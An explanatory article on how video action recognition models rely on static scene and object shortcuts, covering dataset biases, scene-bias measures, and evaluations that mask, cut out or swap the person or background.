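# Static scene shortcuts in action recognition, and how to verify that a model learned the intended concept

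## What action recognition models are meant to learn

Action recognition is a computer vision task in which a program takes a short video clip and outputs the name of what a person in it is doing, such as swimming, opening a door or playing the guitar. The intended concept is what the designers want the program to recognize, which here is the action the person performs. However, a program can often name the action from the place alone, because swimming happens in water and basketball is mostly played on a basketball court. Researchers call a cue like this a shortcut. It predicts the label in the training data but isn't the intended concept, and it fails on clips where the usual cue and the action don't occur together.

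The suspicion that models rely on the scene goes back to at least 2011, when Kuehne, Jhuang and colleagues noted in *HMDB* that most sports are tied to a particular kind of place. In *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025), Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky compared older classifiers with recent models that take text as well as images or video, and found that all of them relied on the background to some degree.

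### A clip in, a list of scores out

*Context Matters* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which each clip has been trimmed to a single action and the possible labels come from a fixed list. The model scores each action on the list, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and picks the label with the highest probability. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average cross-entropy penalty, which for one clip is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. For a swimming clip, the penalty is about 0.1 if the model gives "swimming" a probability of 0.9, and about 1.6 if it gives 0.2.

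Under that formula, a model that reaches 0.9 by detecting a pool incurs exactly the same penalty as one that reaches 0.9 by following the strokes. Ordinary test accuracy (accuracy on held-out videos from the same source as the training videos) does not distinguish them either, because pools accompany swimming just as often in the held-out videos.

### The models

The model families differ in how they compare frames, and some cannot compare them at all. A single-frame network applies an image classifier to each frame and averages the results. *An Effective End-to-End Solution for Multimodal Action Recognition* (2025) notes that such methods need little computation but struggle with complex temporal relationships. They struggle because the average is the same whatever order the frames are in, so a clip of a door opening gets the same scores when played backwards.

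*A Universal Action Space for General Behavior Analysis* (2026) describes the main ways to overcome this limitation. Two-stream networks run one network on the frames and another on optical flow (an estimate of how far each pixel has moved between neighbouring frames), then merge their predictions. 3D convolutions use filters that span several frames as well as several pixels, so they can respond directly to change. Video transformers cut the clip into small blocks of space and time and let each block's representation use information from all the others.

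CLIP, an image-text model trained to match pictures with captions, needs no fixed list of actions. Zhou and colleagues gave it the middle frame of each clip and 400 action names as text, and took the best match as the answer. Used this way, CLIP has no access to movement, but adaptations such as ActionCLIP and X-CLIP add components that relate frames to one another. In a video-language model, an encoder turns the frames into numerical features, a small connecting network (the bridge) converts these into a form a language model can take as input, and the language model answers a question in words. Zhou and colleagues asked these models what action was being performed and offered five choices, including the true action and the action that the background suggested.

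A model whose architecture can compare frames may not learn to do so. *Video Understanding by Design* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with MotionFormer, a transformer design trained separately on three datasets and shown the same cooking video. Heat maps, which mark the pixels an explanation method credits for a prediction, highlighted the surrounding ginger, garlic and coriander after training on one dataset, the path of the knife after another, and the contact between hand and knife after the third. This is only one video, and heat maps are weak evidence, but the example correctly illustrates that training data strongly influence what a model learns.

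### The datasets

Five datasets recur in this literature. *UCF101* (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012) contains 13,320 YouTube clips in 101 classes, many of which involve sports or musical instruments. HMDB51, which Kuehne and colleagues assembled from films and web video, has 6,766 clips in 51 classes, including plain bodily movements such as sitting down, standing up and falling on the floor. Its makers wanted classes that differ in motion more than in pose. Kinetics-400, described in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (Kay, Carreira and colleagues, 2017), is much bigger, with 306,245 clips of about ten seconds, each from a different YouTube video. Paid workers watched the clips without sound and said whether they could see a human performing the named action. A clip needed at least three positive answers to be included.

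For Something-Something, Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017) wrote the labels first and then collected videos to match. In *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, they describe 174 templates, such as "Dropping [something] into [something]", which they asked workers to film themselves acting out with objects of their own choice. They grouped similar actions together, partly to encourage a worker to film several of them with the same object. Some groups include both an action and a pretended version of it, such as poking something and pretending to poke it. Most recent studies use V2, a later and larger release with the same number of classes. Diving48, from Li, Li and Vasconcelos (2018), in *RESOUND*, has 18,404 clips of competitive diving in 48 classes. The board, the pool and the spectators look much the same throughout, and the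 dives differ in take-off, somersaults, twists and body position.

What an action recognition score means depends on the dataset. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which presents a video encoder from Meta, treats Kinetics-400 as a test of appearance, even though its labels name actions, on the ground that single frames generally suffice for such tasks. It treats Something-Something V2 and Diving48 as tests of motion. The results support this distinction. With a small trained classifier on top, the image encoder SigLIP2 and the strongest V-JEPA 2 model both scored 87.3% on Kinetics-400, but on Something-Something V2 SigLIP2 scored 49.9% and V-JEPA 2 scored 77.3%. Kinetics-400 alone would not have shown this difference. The comparison is imperfect because the encoders had different training data, and because the classifier on top of SigLIP2 received features from several frames and could in principle compare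 them. *Factorized Latent Dynamics for Video JEPA* (2026) also uses Something-Something V2 to measure temporal reasoning and Diving48 to measure fine-grained motion.

### A singer on a baseball field

*Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* (Choi, Gao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a man singing on a baseball field. A model that relies heavily on the scene may classify the video as "playing baseball".

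Anything a model can read from one frame of this video is a static cue. This includes the grass, the stands and, if he has them, the man's microphone and team shirt. His pose is also a static cue, and pose can be surprisingly informative. When Kuehne and colleagues had people mark the joints of athletes in an earlier set of nine sports classes, the joint positions in single frames were enough to classify over 98% correctly. Dynamic information, such as the movement of his mouth or the order in which he raises and lowers an arm, can be found only by comparing frames.

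Background bias is reliance on static cues outside the person. Foreground static bias is reliance on the person's still appearance and what they hold or wear, and it is easier to overlook. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* that people can swim without swimsuits, or hold a guitar without playing it. In the singer's case, the two biases may favor different answers, because the field suggests baseball and the microphone suggests singing. A model that correctly answers "singing" may therefore have ignored the field but still not have used anything the man did.

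The distinction between static and dynamic cues is not the same as the distinction between shortcuts and intended cues. Goyal and colleagues warned that networks can "cheat" with camera shake or the overall speed of movement, both of which are dynamic. Dynamic information also ranges from short-term motions to their arrangement over time. Li, Li and Vasconcelos contrast the long jump with the triple jump, which share a stadium and the short-term motions of running and jumping, and differ only in how those motions are arranged over time.

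### Available, encoded, used

Saying that a model "has a scene bias" can mean at least three things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The claim that a model has learned a scene shortcut can mean three things. The first is that the scene is *available* as a cue because, for example, baseball fields appear with baseball in the dataset. This can be checked without the model by measuring how well a classifier does from the scene alone, and on several popular datasets it does very well. The second is that the model has *encoded* the scene, so that its internal activity distinguishes a baseball field from a kitchen. The usual evidence is a probe, a small classifier trained on that activity. The third is that the model *uses* the scene, so that its answer depends on it. Showing this requires changing the scene, holding the rest of the video as fixed as possible,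 and seeing whether the answer changes.

A model must encode a cue internally for the cue to affect its output, but encoding a cue does not mean the model uses it. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), a study of language models, likewise states that extractability is necessary but not sufficient for use. To test for use, *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from a language model's internal representation and measures how the model's performance changes. A model can also encode a cue that was not available in the training set. An encoder pretrained on millions of photographs may well distinguish pools from kitchens even if its later training on actions did not reward the distinction.

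A video model can encode information without using it in its answers. In *V-JEPA-LM*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) tested a video-language model on 540 three-choice questions about relative speed. The model was built on a V-JEPA encoder and trained on ordinary captions and questions. A probe on the encoder's features found the right answer 86.7% of the time, and a probe after the bridge to the language model found it 83.5% of the time. The model itself scored 33.7%, where chance is 33.3%, and gave the same answer to a clip and a re-timed copy in 89% of cases. Another model with the same frozen encoder scored 92.8% after training on a mixture that also contained questions answerable only from changes in the video. The speed information had therefore reached the first language model, but training on captions and ordinary questions had not led the model to use it. By the same reasoning, a probe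 that finds "baseball field" inside an action classifier does not show that the classifier used the field to identify the action.

A further claim is that the model can recognise the movement when nothing else identifies the action. Evidence about scenes cannot establish this. If a test shows that a model does not use the background to recognise singing, the model may still be using the microphone, or the singer's pose if the microphone is removed. Ruling out cues one at a time shows which cues the model can do without, but not whether it has learned the movement. Conversely, a model might recognise singing from movement in front of a blank wall but still answer "baseball" when the singer is on a baseball field, because there the scene outweighs the movement.

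These two failures can produce the same wrong answer. Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) show a video on a soccer field that 3D convolutional networks of the time labelled "shooting goal" regardless of what the person was doing. The networks may have partly recognised the real action but given more weight to the field, or they may never have learned to recognise that action outside its usual setting. This one error is not enough to tell which happened, and the two problems would need different remedies.

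### Whether context is legitimate evidence

The "intended concept" is open to reasonable dispute, because people routinely use context to recognise actions. Somebody who sees a distant figure waist-deep in the sea assumes the person is bathing and is usually right. Li, Li and Vasconcelos, who built their dataset to remove static cues, write that "there is nothing intrinsically wrong about biases" and that a system should detect people if doing so helps it recognise certain actions. They worry instead about what researchers conclude from the scores. Context also carries real information, and models that discard it tend to lose accuracy on ordinary videos.

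The case for using context can be stated in terms of odds. The odds of singing versus baseball, given the field and the movement, equal the odds given the field alone multiplied by how much more probable the movement is under singing than under baseball. This assumes that how people sing or play does not depend on where they are. If there are a thousand players on baseball fields for every singer, and the movement is a hundred times more probable under singing, the odds are still ten to one for baseball. An ideal observer would answer "baseball" and be right ten times out of eleven, so on this view the singer is just one of the cases the observer gets wrong.

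But the defence holds only if the thousand-to-one ratio is true where the model will be used, not just among YouTube uploads, and if the model actually weighs the movement. If it has learned so little about singing that the second factor stays near one whatever the man does, it is relying on the first factor alone.

The labels add to the difficulty because they do not all name the same kind of thing. Kay and colleagues note that some Kinetics classes, such as different types of swimming, need temporal reasoning, while others, such as playing different wind instruments, depend more on the object. For "playing guitar", the guitar is surely part of the concept. If the player held a broom instead, most people would withdraw the label or at least qualify it. But a guitar can rest on somebody's lap without being played, so the object is not enough, and the stage behind the player is not part of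 the concept. Goyal and colleagues make a related point about "opening", which looks very different for a door, a zipper and a mouth. The word means what these cases share, which is parts moving aside to reveal what is behind them, but any video of it must also show a particular thing that opens.

The way Kinetics was built makes the intended concept even less clear. Still-image classifiers, built from Google image searches, first selected the moments in each video that most resembled photographs of the action. Workers then answered a question about a human performing the action, but they saw only the selected clips. The dataset therefore arguably defines its actions partly by how they look in a still image. *Scenes Objects Actions* (2018) instead labels scene, object and action separately, which lets researchers study how the three occur together.

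Li, Li and Vasconcelos concede that the representation a task needs is generally unknown. Designers therefore have to decide which cues the model should use. A workable test is to ask, for each cue, whether the label should change if the cue changed but the person's movement did not. For someone searching a holiday archive for beach volleyball, perhaps it should, and mislabelling an occasional singer does no harm.

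Relying on the scene is a problem when an application needs to recognize the action itself. Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025), in *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, warn that models which rely on static cues appear to work better but often do worse in real-world applications. This could happen in care monitoring, where a camera in a resident's bedroom records the same bed and carpet whether the resident sits down, stands up or falls. The background therefore gives almost no information about which action occurred. Even a single frame of someone lying on the carpet may not distinguish a fall from a stretching exercise. Falls are also rare, so a model that predicts the usual bedroom activities will nearly always be right but will miss the falls, which matter most. In driving, a model that associates "crossing the road" with painted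 stripes will do well at marked crossings but miss a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars.

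## Why a model can score well without using movement

In the care-home bedroom the scene was almost useless as a cue. In most of the popular datasets it is a good one.

### How much the scene gives away

Li, Li and Vasconcelos proposed a measure that later studies of scene bias have borrowed. It compares the accuracy a classifier can reach from scene features alone with the accuracy of random guessing:

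scene bias = ln(accuracy from scene features / chance accuracy)

A value of zero means that the scene is no help. The scale is logarithmic, so each increase of 0.69 doubles the ratio.

The first accuracy came from a procedure that never compares one frame with another. It used ResNet-50, an image network, trained to distinguish 365 kinds of place and then kept fixed. Each video frame was represented by the 2,048 numbers in the network's next-to-last layer. A linear classifier, which can only add up weighted features, learned to predict the action from those numbers. At test time, its scores were averaged over 25 frames of each clip.

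Choi and colleagues calculate a score for UCF101 by dividing the accuracy from scene features (59.7%) by the accuracy from guessing (1.0%) and taking the natural log, which gives 4.09. Diving48's score is 1.26, so scene features did about 3.5 times as well as guessing on that dataset. With 48 classes, that is still only about 7% accuracy.

The table gives the scores that Li, Li and Vasconcelos published for five datasets. The last two columns are calculated from their scores and chance levels.

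| Dataset | Classes | Scene bias | Highest possible score | Accuracy from scene features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTH | 6 | 1.39 | 1.8 | 68% |
| Diving48 | 48 | 1.26 | 3.9 | 7% |
| HMDB51 | 51 | 2.92 | 3.9 | 37% |
| UCF101 | 101 | 4.09 | 4.6 | 60% |
| Kinetics | 400 | 3.96 | 6.0 | 13% |

UCF101 appears far more scene-biased than Diving48 whichever column one reads. Other comparisons are less reliable. KTH, an early dataset of six actions, has nearly the same score as Diving48, yet scene features classify about two thirds of its clips correctly. With six classes, accuracy cannot exceed six times chance, however informative the scene is. Kinetics has almost the same score as UCF101, but scene features classify only 13% of its clips correctly. Li, Li and Vasconcelos noticed that bias tends to rise with the number of classes and took this as a warning about larger datasets, but part of the rise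 comes from the formula, because the maximum possible score increases with the number of classes.

The score also depends on the feature extractor. The definition assumes the best possible classifier on scene features, but the measurement uses one network with one linear classifier, so the published scores are lower bounds. The place network also receives the whole frame, including the person. The KTH clips have fixed backgrounds, so a network that reaches 68% there is probably using the person's size and posture. Li, Li and Vasconcelos repeated the measurement with networks trained on objects and on attributes of people. The three scores were close together on each dataset, and the object score was always the highest (4.33 on UCF101, or about 76% accuracy). The researchers suggest that the biases are interdependent. Another possible explanation is that the three networks extract much the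 same information from the same pixels, despite their different training labels.

### One frame, or several averaged

A more direct check is to train a network on the action labels themselves without letting it compare frames. The usual choice is the Temporal Segment Network (TSN), which averages its results over a few frames. Li, Liu and colleagues cite TSN accuracies of 83.03% on UCF101 after training with three frames per video, and 48.95% on HMDB51 with eight. They infer that many UCF101 frames contain static cues correlated with the label, and that such frames are less common in HMDB51.

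Both figures come from the list of *recognition models* in MMAction2, an open-source toolkit, and both networks started from weights trained on ImageNet photographs. Starting from weights trained on Kinetics raised the HMDB51 figure to 56.08%. A frame-averaging baseline is therefore also a lower bound on the accuracy possible from stills, because a network with better pretraining can extract more from them.

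Extra frames might improve accuracy because they contain more views of the scene, or because they let a network compare frames. Results listed in *No frame left behind* (2021) help to separate these two reasons. TSM, one of the networks listed, passes part of each frame's features to the neighbouring frames. With a single frame there are no neighbours, so it works as an ordinary image classifier. All three networks below were pretrained on Kinetics.

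| Network | Frames | UCF101 | HMDB51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSM | 1 | 91.2% | 65.1% |
| TSN (averages frames) | 8 | 91.7% | 64.7% |
| TSM | 8 | 95.9% | 73.5% |

Using eight frames instead of one made almost no difference when the network only averaged them. Passing information between frames added about 4 points on UCF101 and 9 on HMDB51, which is roughly how much this network gained from comparing frames. A model that never compared them would still score fairly well on UCF101.

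On other datasets, the MMAction2 list reports about 70 to 72% for TSN on Kinetics-400 and 28.59% on Something-Something V2. Surprisingly, TSN reaches 71.27% on Diving48 with eight frames, and TSM reaches only 75.99%. In 2018, Li, Li and Vasconcelos had reported 16.77% for TSN on Diving48. The labels and training recipes may differ, so the size of the increase means little. But 71% from averaged stills is hard to reconcile with the idea that stills reveal almost nothing about the action. The scene score of 1.26 can still be correct, because a tucked diver and a straight one look different in a photograph even with the same pool behind them. Low scene bias therefore does not imply that static cues in general are scarce. Evidence from inside trained networks also suggests that Diving48 is less dynamic than its makers assumed.

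A high score from still frames doesn't show whether movement is also informative. On Kinetics-400, MMAction2 lists a score of 55.70% for a version of TSN that receives only optical flow, 70.91% for the matching version that receives ordinary frames, and 72.76% for the two combined. Optical flow also reveals the outlines of moving bodies, so the 55.70% doesn't measure the value of movement alone. But the small gain from combining the two networks suggests that they mostly classify the same clips correctly, so either ordinary frames or optical flow would probably be enough for many Kinetics videos.

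### Choosing classes and videos that need time

If most videos in a benchmark can be solved from still frames, one remedy is to find those that can't. *Only Time Can Tell* (Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues, 2019) used human annotators for this, because selecting the classes on which some network fails would tie the selection to that network's weaknesses. The annotators watched 15 to 30 videos per class with the frames in random order, then chose among 5 to 15 related actions. Shuffled frames played in one place create a false impression of motion, so successive frames appeared alternately on the left and right of the screen, like a slide show.

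A class counted as "temporal" if people recognised it more than 70% of the time in the intact videos and shuffling the frames lowered their accuracy by more than 40 points for Kinetics or 60 for Something-Something. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues also added classes that often caused confusion. This gave 50 temporal classes, 32 of the 400 in Kinetics and 18 of the 174 in Something-Something. They include ski jumping, which people confused with other kinds of skiing, and playing cards, which they confused with shuffling cards. People could identify many classes from shuffled frames even in Something-Something, whose designers had tried to separate actions from objects.

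I3D, a 3D convolutional network, had the highest overall accuracy of the networks tested, at 51.53%. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues then subtracted each network's accuracy on 50 static classes from its accuracy on the temporal classes. I3D scored 3.60 points on this measure, behind two other 3D networks that scored 5.19 and 4.21 despite having lower overall accuracy. The researchers suspect that I3D's starting weights, which were trained on images, favour static classes.

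However, in one of their experiments, a network that processed each frame separately did about as well on the temporal classes as on the static ones, scoring 1.13 points higher on the temporal classes. The two sets may differ in difficulty for other reasons, but it seems that a network trained on thousands of labelled frames can find cues in stills that people do not, or at least not within a few seconds. Classes in which people need the order of events are therefore promising for testing a model, but a model may still be able to recognise them without using that order.

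*Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions* (Shvetsova, Nagrani and colleagues, 2025) selects individual videos and looks at objects instead of scenes. A vision-language model describes eight frames of each video, and a language model reduces each description to a list of visible objects, such as "person, makeup brush, makeup sponge". The paper tests how often these lists are enough to name the action.

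They answer this question in two ways. The first method matches the lists to the action names by similarity of meaning, without training on the dataset. It captures common-sense associations, such as a piano with playing the piano. The second trains a linear classifier on the dataset's training videos, so it can also exploit accidental associations, such as a bunch of flowers with applying makeup.

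| Dataset | Object lists, no training | Object lists, trained classifier | Test videos they call object-biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 63.3% | 80.3% | 73% |
| Kinetics-400 | 45.9% | 60.7% | 55% |
| Something-Something V2 | 5.3% | 13.6% | 7% |

Shvetsova and colleagues interpret the gain from training as evidence of correlations specific to each dataset. Some of the gain may instead arise because the trained classifier also learns the dataset's boundaries between similar labels. The descriptions are imperfect but usable. When people checked 761 listed objects, they confirmed that 87.6% were visible.

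The last column gives the share of test videos that all nine versions of the trained classifier got right from objects alone. Removing these videos leaves a harder test set, without the artefacts that come from cutting people out of videos. The harder set still isn't a test of movement, because the remaining videos may be solvable from the scene, pose, or objects that the description missed. Shvetsova and colleagues report that on Kinetics-400 a description of the best-scoring single frame did as well as descriptions of all eight (48.0% in both cases). This doesn't show that movement is unnecessary, because every description came from a still, so the eight-frame version contained no movement either.

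Estimates of how well static cues predict actions in Kinetics vary widely across these studies. Accuracy is 13% with fixed scene features, 61% with lists of objects, and about 71% with a network trained on the frames themselves. The datasets and splits differ slightly, but most of the variation comes from the measurement method.

### Two rules that agree on 98% of videos

You can seldom tell from ordinary test accuracy whether a model relies on these static cues. For example, suppose a test set has 1,000 videos, and the correct label is "swimming" if and only if somebody performs a swimming stroke.

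| | Swimming stroke | No swimming stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | 490 | 10 |
| No pool | 10 | 490 |

In a set of 1,000 videos, ten show people swimming in lakes and ten show people chatting beside a pool. In the other 980, swimming strokes appear only when there is a pool, and every video with a pool has them. A rule that answers "swimming" whenever there is a pool therefore gives the same answer on those 980 videos as a rule that looks for a stroke. The stroke rule is always right, so the pool rule scores 98% without using movement.

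A model that applied the stroke rule perfectly would beat the pool rule by two points, but real models misread movement. Suppose a model that follows the stroke rule misjudges the stroke in 3% of videos, with or without a pool. It would score 97%, one point less than the pool rule, so picking the model with the higher score would mean picking the wrong one. On a shifted test that contains only swimming in lakes and chats beside pools, the stroke model would still score 97%, while the pool rule would score zero.

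A larger test set from the same source does not help, because the proportions stay the same. Li, Li and Vasconcelos compare this to a researcher who has only biased coins, which all land heads 30% of the time. More tosses make the estimate of 30% more precise, but it is still wrong for coins in general.

A model need not choose one rule, of course. It could weigh both cues, and this turns out to be less reassuring than it sounds. Before looking at either cue, the odds of swimming are even. A pool multiplies them by 490/10, or 49. A stroke detector that is right 97% of the time changes them by a factor of 97/3, or about 32, in whichever direction it points. When there is a pool and the detector finds no stroke, the odds are 49/32, roughly 1.5 to 1 in favour of swimming, and the model answers "swimming" with a probability of about 60%. Had the detector found a stroke, the probability would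 have been 99.9%. The movement has a large effect on the model's confidence, but the answer is the same as the pool rule's on all 1,000 videos. For movement to win these conflicts, the detector would have to be wrong less than 2% of the time, which is how often the pool itself misleads. (The calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes have nothing to do with whether there is a pool.)

Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, ran a real experiment of this kind with images of handwritten digits. They gave each digit its own background colour and varied how often the training images followed the pairing. On test images with the same pairing, an ordinary network scored 100% at every setting. They then assigned the test colours at random:

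| Training images with the usual colour | Accuracy, usual pairing | Accuracy, random colours |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 100% | 10.4% |
| 99.7% | 100% | 33.4% |
| 99.5% | 100% | 72.1% |
| 99.0% | 100% | 89.1% |

Guessing gives 10%, so the first network had learned little beyond the colours, while the last could read digits fairly well. Yet their ordinary scores were identical. Video models with similar ordinary scores can also differ in this way. Li, Liu and colleagues trained the same networks with several methods and found that ordinary accuracies were within about 2 points of each other, but accuracies on shifted tests differed by more than 15 points.

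### Why training may settle on the easier rule

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos and colleagues argue that only some of the rules that fit a network's training data also work on new data from the same source, and only a few of those are what the designers intended. Ordinary testing rules out those that merely memorise the training set, but not a shortcut such as labelling a clip "swimming" because it shows a pool. They therefore recommend testing on data in which the shortcut no longer works, and warn against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its score.

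D'Amour and colleagues (2020) make a weaker claim, which is harder to dispute, that a training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently elsewhere. They call such a procedure underspecified. In one experiment, they trained fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Accuracy was almost the same across the classifiers on ordinary images but varied considerably more on some kinds of corrupted image. So if two training runs of a swimming classifier both reach 98%, one may rely on the pool more than the other, and the results of testing one may not apply to the other. Ordinary accuracy therefore can't show whether a model relies on the shortcut, though underspecification doesn't imply that it will.

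Shah, Tamuly and colleagues tested whether training favours a shortcut in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They trained networks on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. Either half was enough to determine the label, but the networks relied on the digit, the simpler cue. Randomising the digits reduced accuracy to about chance, while randomising the photographs made almost no difference.

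The digit was always right, so the networks had no reason to learn about trucks. Real datasets contain exceptions, and even a few can change what a network learns. In the experiment by Bahng and colleagues, a network mostly learned the shapes of digits when just 1% of its training images had an unusual colour. That figure does not carry over to video, because a swimming stroke is presumably much harder to learn than the shape of a digit, so the 2% of unusual videos in the swimming example may be too few. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2024), Hermann and colleagues varied how well a cue predicts the label separately from how easily a network can extract it. They found that networks with even one hidden layer could prefer the easier cue to a more predictive one.

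A model that relies on a shortcut may still have learned something about the intended concept. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) took image classifiers that had learned to associate birds with their backgrounds and retrained only the last layer, on data without that association. This removed much of the reliance on backgrounds, so the networks must already have encoded the birds quite well but given them too little weight. An action classifier that relies on the pool to recognize swimming may likewise have learned something about strokes.

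None of these experiments used video, but they make it plausible that a video network would learn to rely on static cues, particularly if it starts from weights trained on photographs and can therefore recognise a pool before training on any video. Only tests on a given model can show how strongly it relies on them.

### The same dataset, different models

Shvetsova and colleagues ran 24 video classifiers on their reduced test sets. On UCF101, one model dropped from 99.0% on all test videos to 98.1% on those that could not be classified from object lists alone. Another dropped from 81.4% to 57.7%. They conclude that larger models, and models trained on more data, appear more robust to object bias.

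The two drops, 0.9 and 23.7 points, are not good measures of how much each model relies on objects, because the first model's score could not drop far. It makes only one error in a hundred on the full test set, and the reduced set keeps 27% of those videos, so it would still score about 96% even if all its errors were in the reduced set. Error rates give a fairer comparison. The first model errs about 1.9 times as often on the reduced set as on the full one, and the second about 2.3 times as often, so the models still differ, but by far less than the raw drops suggest.

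Even the error rates do not isolate the effect of using objects. Videos with a clear, well-lit guitar may be easier in every respect, including for a model that follows the player's hands, so removing them could lower that model's accuracy too. The finding that object lists solve 73% of UCF101 describes the dataset, so it holds for both models. It shows that the shortcut is available, but not whether either model uses it.

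## Removing the person or changing the background

Researchers can test whether a model uses the background by editing a video and checking whether the model's prediction changes. They can remove the person and keep the background, keep the person and remove the background, or put the person in a scene that suggests a different action.

### Blacking out the middle of the frame

In *Human Action Recognition without Human*, He, Shirakabe and colleagues (2016) took a two-stream network trained on UCF101 and, without retraining it, blacked out the middle of every frame, where the person usually is. Then they blacked out everything except the middle instead.

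| What the network received | Ordinary frames | Optical flow | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 74.86% | 80.33% | 84.30% |
| Middle only | 51.26% | 40.50% | 56.91% |
| Surroundings only | 45.33% | 26.80% | 47.42% |

The 47.42% accuracy without the middle of the picture is far above the roughly 1% expected from guessing. Most of that accuracy seems to come from still appearance. When the middle was removed, the optical-flow network lost two thirds of its accuracy, while the network that received ordinary frames lost only about 40%.

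The mask was crude, however, and left people partly visible in 1,114 of the 3,783 test videos (29%), so some of the 47.42% may come from visible arms and legs. The middle of the picture contains water, grass and guitars as well as people, so the 56.91% doesn't measure the person alone.

The two accuracies add up to 104%, more than the network scored on whole frames, so it must have been able to classify some videos from either part alone. If it also got the whole video right whenever one part was enough, such videos make up at least 20% of the test set.

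### Cutting the person out

Chung, Wu and Russakovsky (2022), in *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation*, used a much more careful edit than the black rectangle. Their Human-centric Analysis Toolkit (HAT) first outlines the people in every frame with a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to a category. An inpainting network then replaces the people with plausible background to produce a "Background-Only" video.

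To make a "Human-Only" video, the toolkit keeps the people's pixels and fills the rest with the average colour of the whole dataset. Chung and colleagues avoided using each frame's own average colour because it can reveal the setting, such as green for a sports field or blue for water.

The last edit, "Action-Swap", pastes the person from one video onto the Background-Only version of another. For example, it could put a singer on a baseball field with the players removed. The new background can come from the person's own class, a random other class, one of the five classes with the most similar scenes, or one of the 200 with the least similar scenes. To measure similarity, Chung and colleagues ran a place-recognition network on every video, averaged its output for each class and compared the averages.

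They used only videos in which people fill between 5% and 50% of every frame, which left 5,631 of the 19,877 Kinetics-400 validation videos. They pasted each person onto three different backgrounds.

HAT has four main measures:

- Background-Only Ratio = accuracy on Background-Only videos / ordinary accuracy
- Human-Only Ratio = accuracy on Human-Only videos / ordinary accuracy
- Swap Human Accuracy = share of swapped videos in which the model names the person's action
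- Swap Background Error = share of swapped videos in which the model names the action that the background came from

Chung and colleagues applied these tests to 74 Kinetics models from MMAction2, covering 14 designs published up to 2021. The Background-Only Ratio was about 0.7 for every model. The accuracy of one version of SlowFast, a 3D convolutional network, fell from 78.10% to 56.14% when the people were removed. With only the people visible, accuracy was around 20%, a Human-Only Ratio of about 0.3. On random swaps, every model favoured the background. On average, the models named the background's action 29.5% of the time and the person's action 16.8% of the time.

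### Is 70% of the accuracy due to the background?

The Background-Only Ratio doesn't measure how much of a model's accuracy depends on the background, because the person and the background are partly redundant cues. Chung and colleagues therefore can't conclude from it that around "70% of the accuracy is coming from the non-human regions". Suppose one model recognises every action from the person, and can also recognise 70% of them from the background. Another recognises 70% from the background and only the other 30% from the person. Both have a Background-Only Ratio of 0.7, but the first never needs the background. Nor do the ratios for the background alone and the person alone have to add up to one, as they roughly do in HAT. In the experiment by He and colleagues, they are 0.56 and 0.68, which add up to 1.24.

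The low Human-Only Ratio suggests that these models are more like the second one. But a model might also fail on Human-Only videos because it was never trained on cut-out figures against a plain background. Fukuzawa, Hara and colleagues (2025) provide a way to check this in *Can masking background and object reduce static bias for zero-shot action recognition?* They trained ViFi-CLIP, which averages CLIP's features over the frames, on 200 Kinetics classes with 16 videos each. It scored 68.87% on ordinary videos, 50.27% with a plain rectangle over the person, and 12.08% with the person alone.

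They then repeated the training with the background masked half the time. Accuracy with the person alone more than doubled, to 26.08%, while the other two scores fell by about one point or less. The ratio for the person alone rose from 0.18 to 0.38. Some of the gain probably comes from familiarity with masked videos, but some may come from better recognition of what people are doing, since accuracy also rose a little on unedited videos of mimed actions. Even so, the model remained much less accurate with the person alone than with the background alone.

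HAT treats anything a person holds as background. In a video of somebody drinking coffee, the mug stays behind when the drinker is erased, and it disappears when the drinker is pasted elsewhere. A high Background-Only Ratio therefore doesn't distinguish a model that recognises kitchens from one that recognises mugs. The Human-Only test is also unfair for labels such as "playing guitar", because the edit removes the guitar.

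Held objects probably don't account for the whole effect. Fukuzawa and colleagues' rectangle hides much of what a person holds close to the body, yet ViFi-CLIP kept 73% of its accuracy. However, a rectangle that follows a person also shows where they are, how they move through the frame and whether they are upright or lying down.

### What the swapped videos add

Swapping the background gives more direct evidence that a model uses it, because the person stays the same. The table shows four of the networks that Chung and colleagues tested. Where there are two numbers, the first is Swap Human Accuracy and the second is Swap Background Error, both in percent.

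| Network | Own class | Similar scene | Random class | Dissimilar scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSN | 60.2 | 23.4 / 26.7 | 13.3 / 28.1 | 11.9 / 32.7 |
| TIN | 58.6 | 27.1 / 21.0 | 18.3 / 20.8 | 16.6 / 23.5 |
| SlowFast | 69.6 | 29.2 / 29.4 | 18.2 / 33.6 | 15.4 / 40.0 |
| CSN, with large-scale pretraining | 72.9 | 35.6 / 28.4 | 25.2 / 32.2 | 22.1 / 38.0 |

The own-class column is a useful control because the person and the background match in those videos, but the cut edges, odd positions and missing objects remain. Across the networks in the paper's main results, accuracy on these videos was 7 to 13 points lower than on ordinary videos. This difference only roughly estimates the effect of editing, because the swapped videos come from a selected part of the test set.

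Replacing an own-class background with a random one lowered SlowFast's score by another 51 points. Both sets of videos involve pasting, so pasting can't easily explain this drop, and the background clearly affects the model's answer.

But the drop could happen because the new background misleads the network, or because the old one no longer provides clues. Overall, the 74 models named the person's action in 16.8% of random swaps, slightly below their roughly 20% on a plain background. The video sets differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that in most cases the networks had not recognised the action from the cut-out person alone, and that a conflicting background lowered accuracy only a little further.

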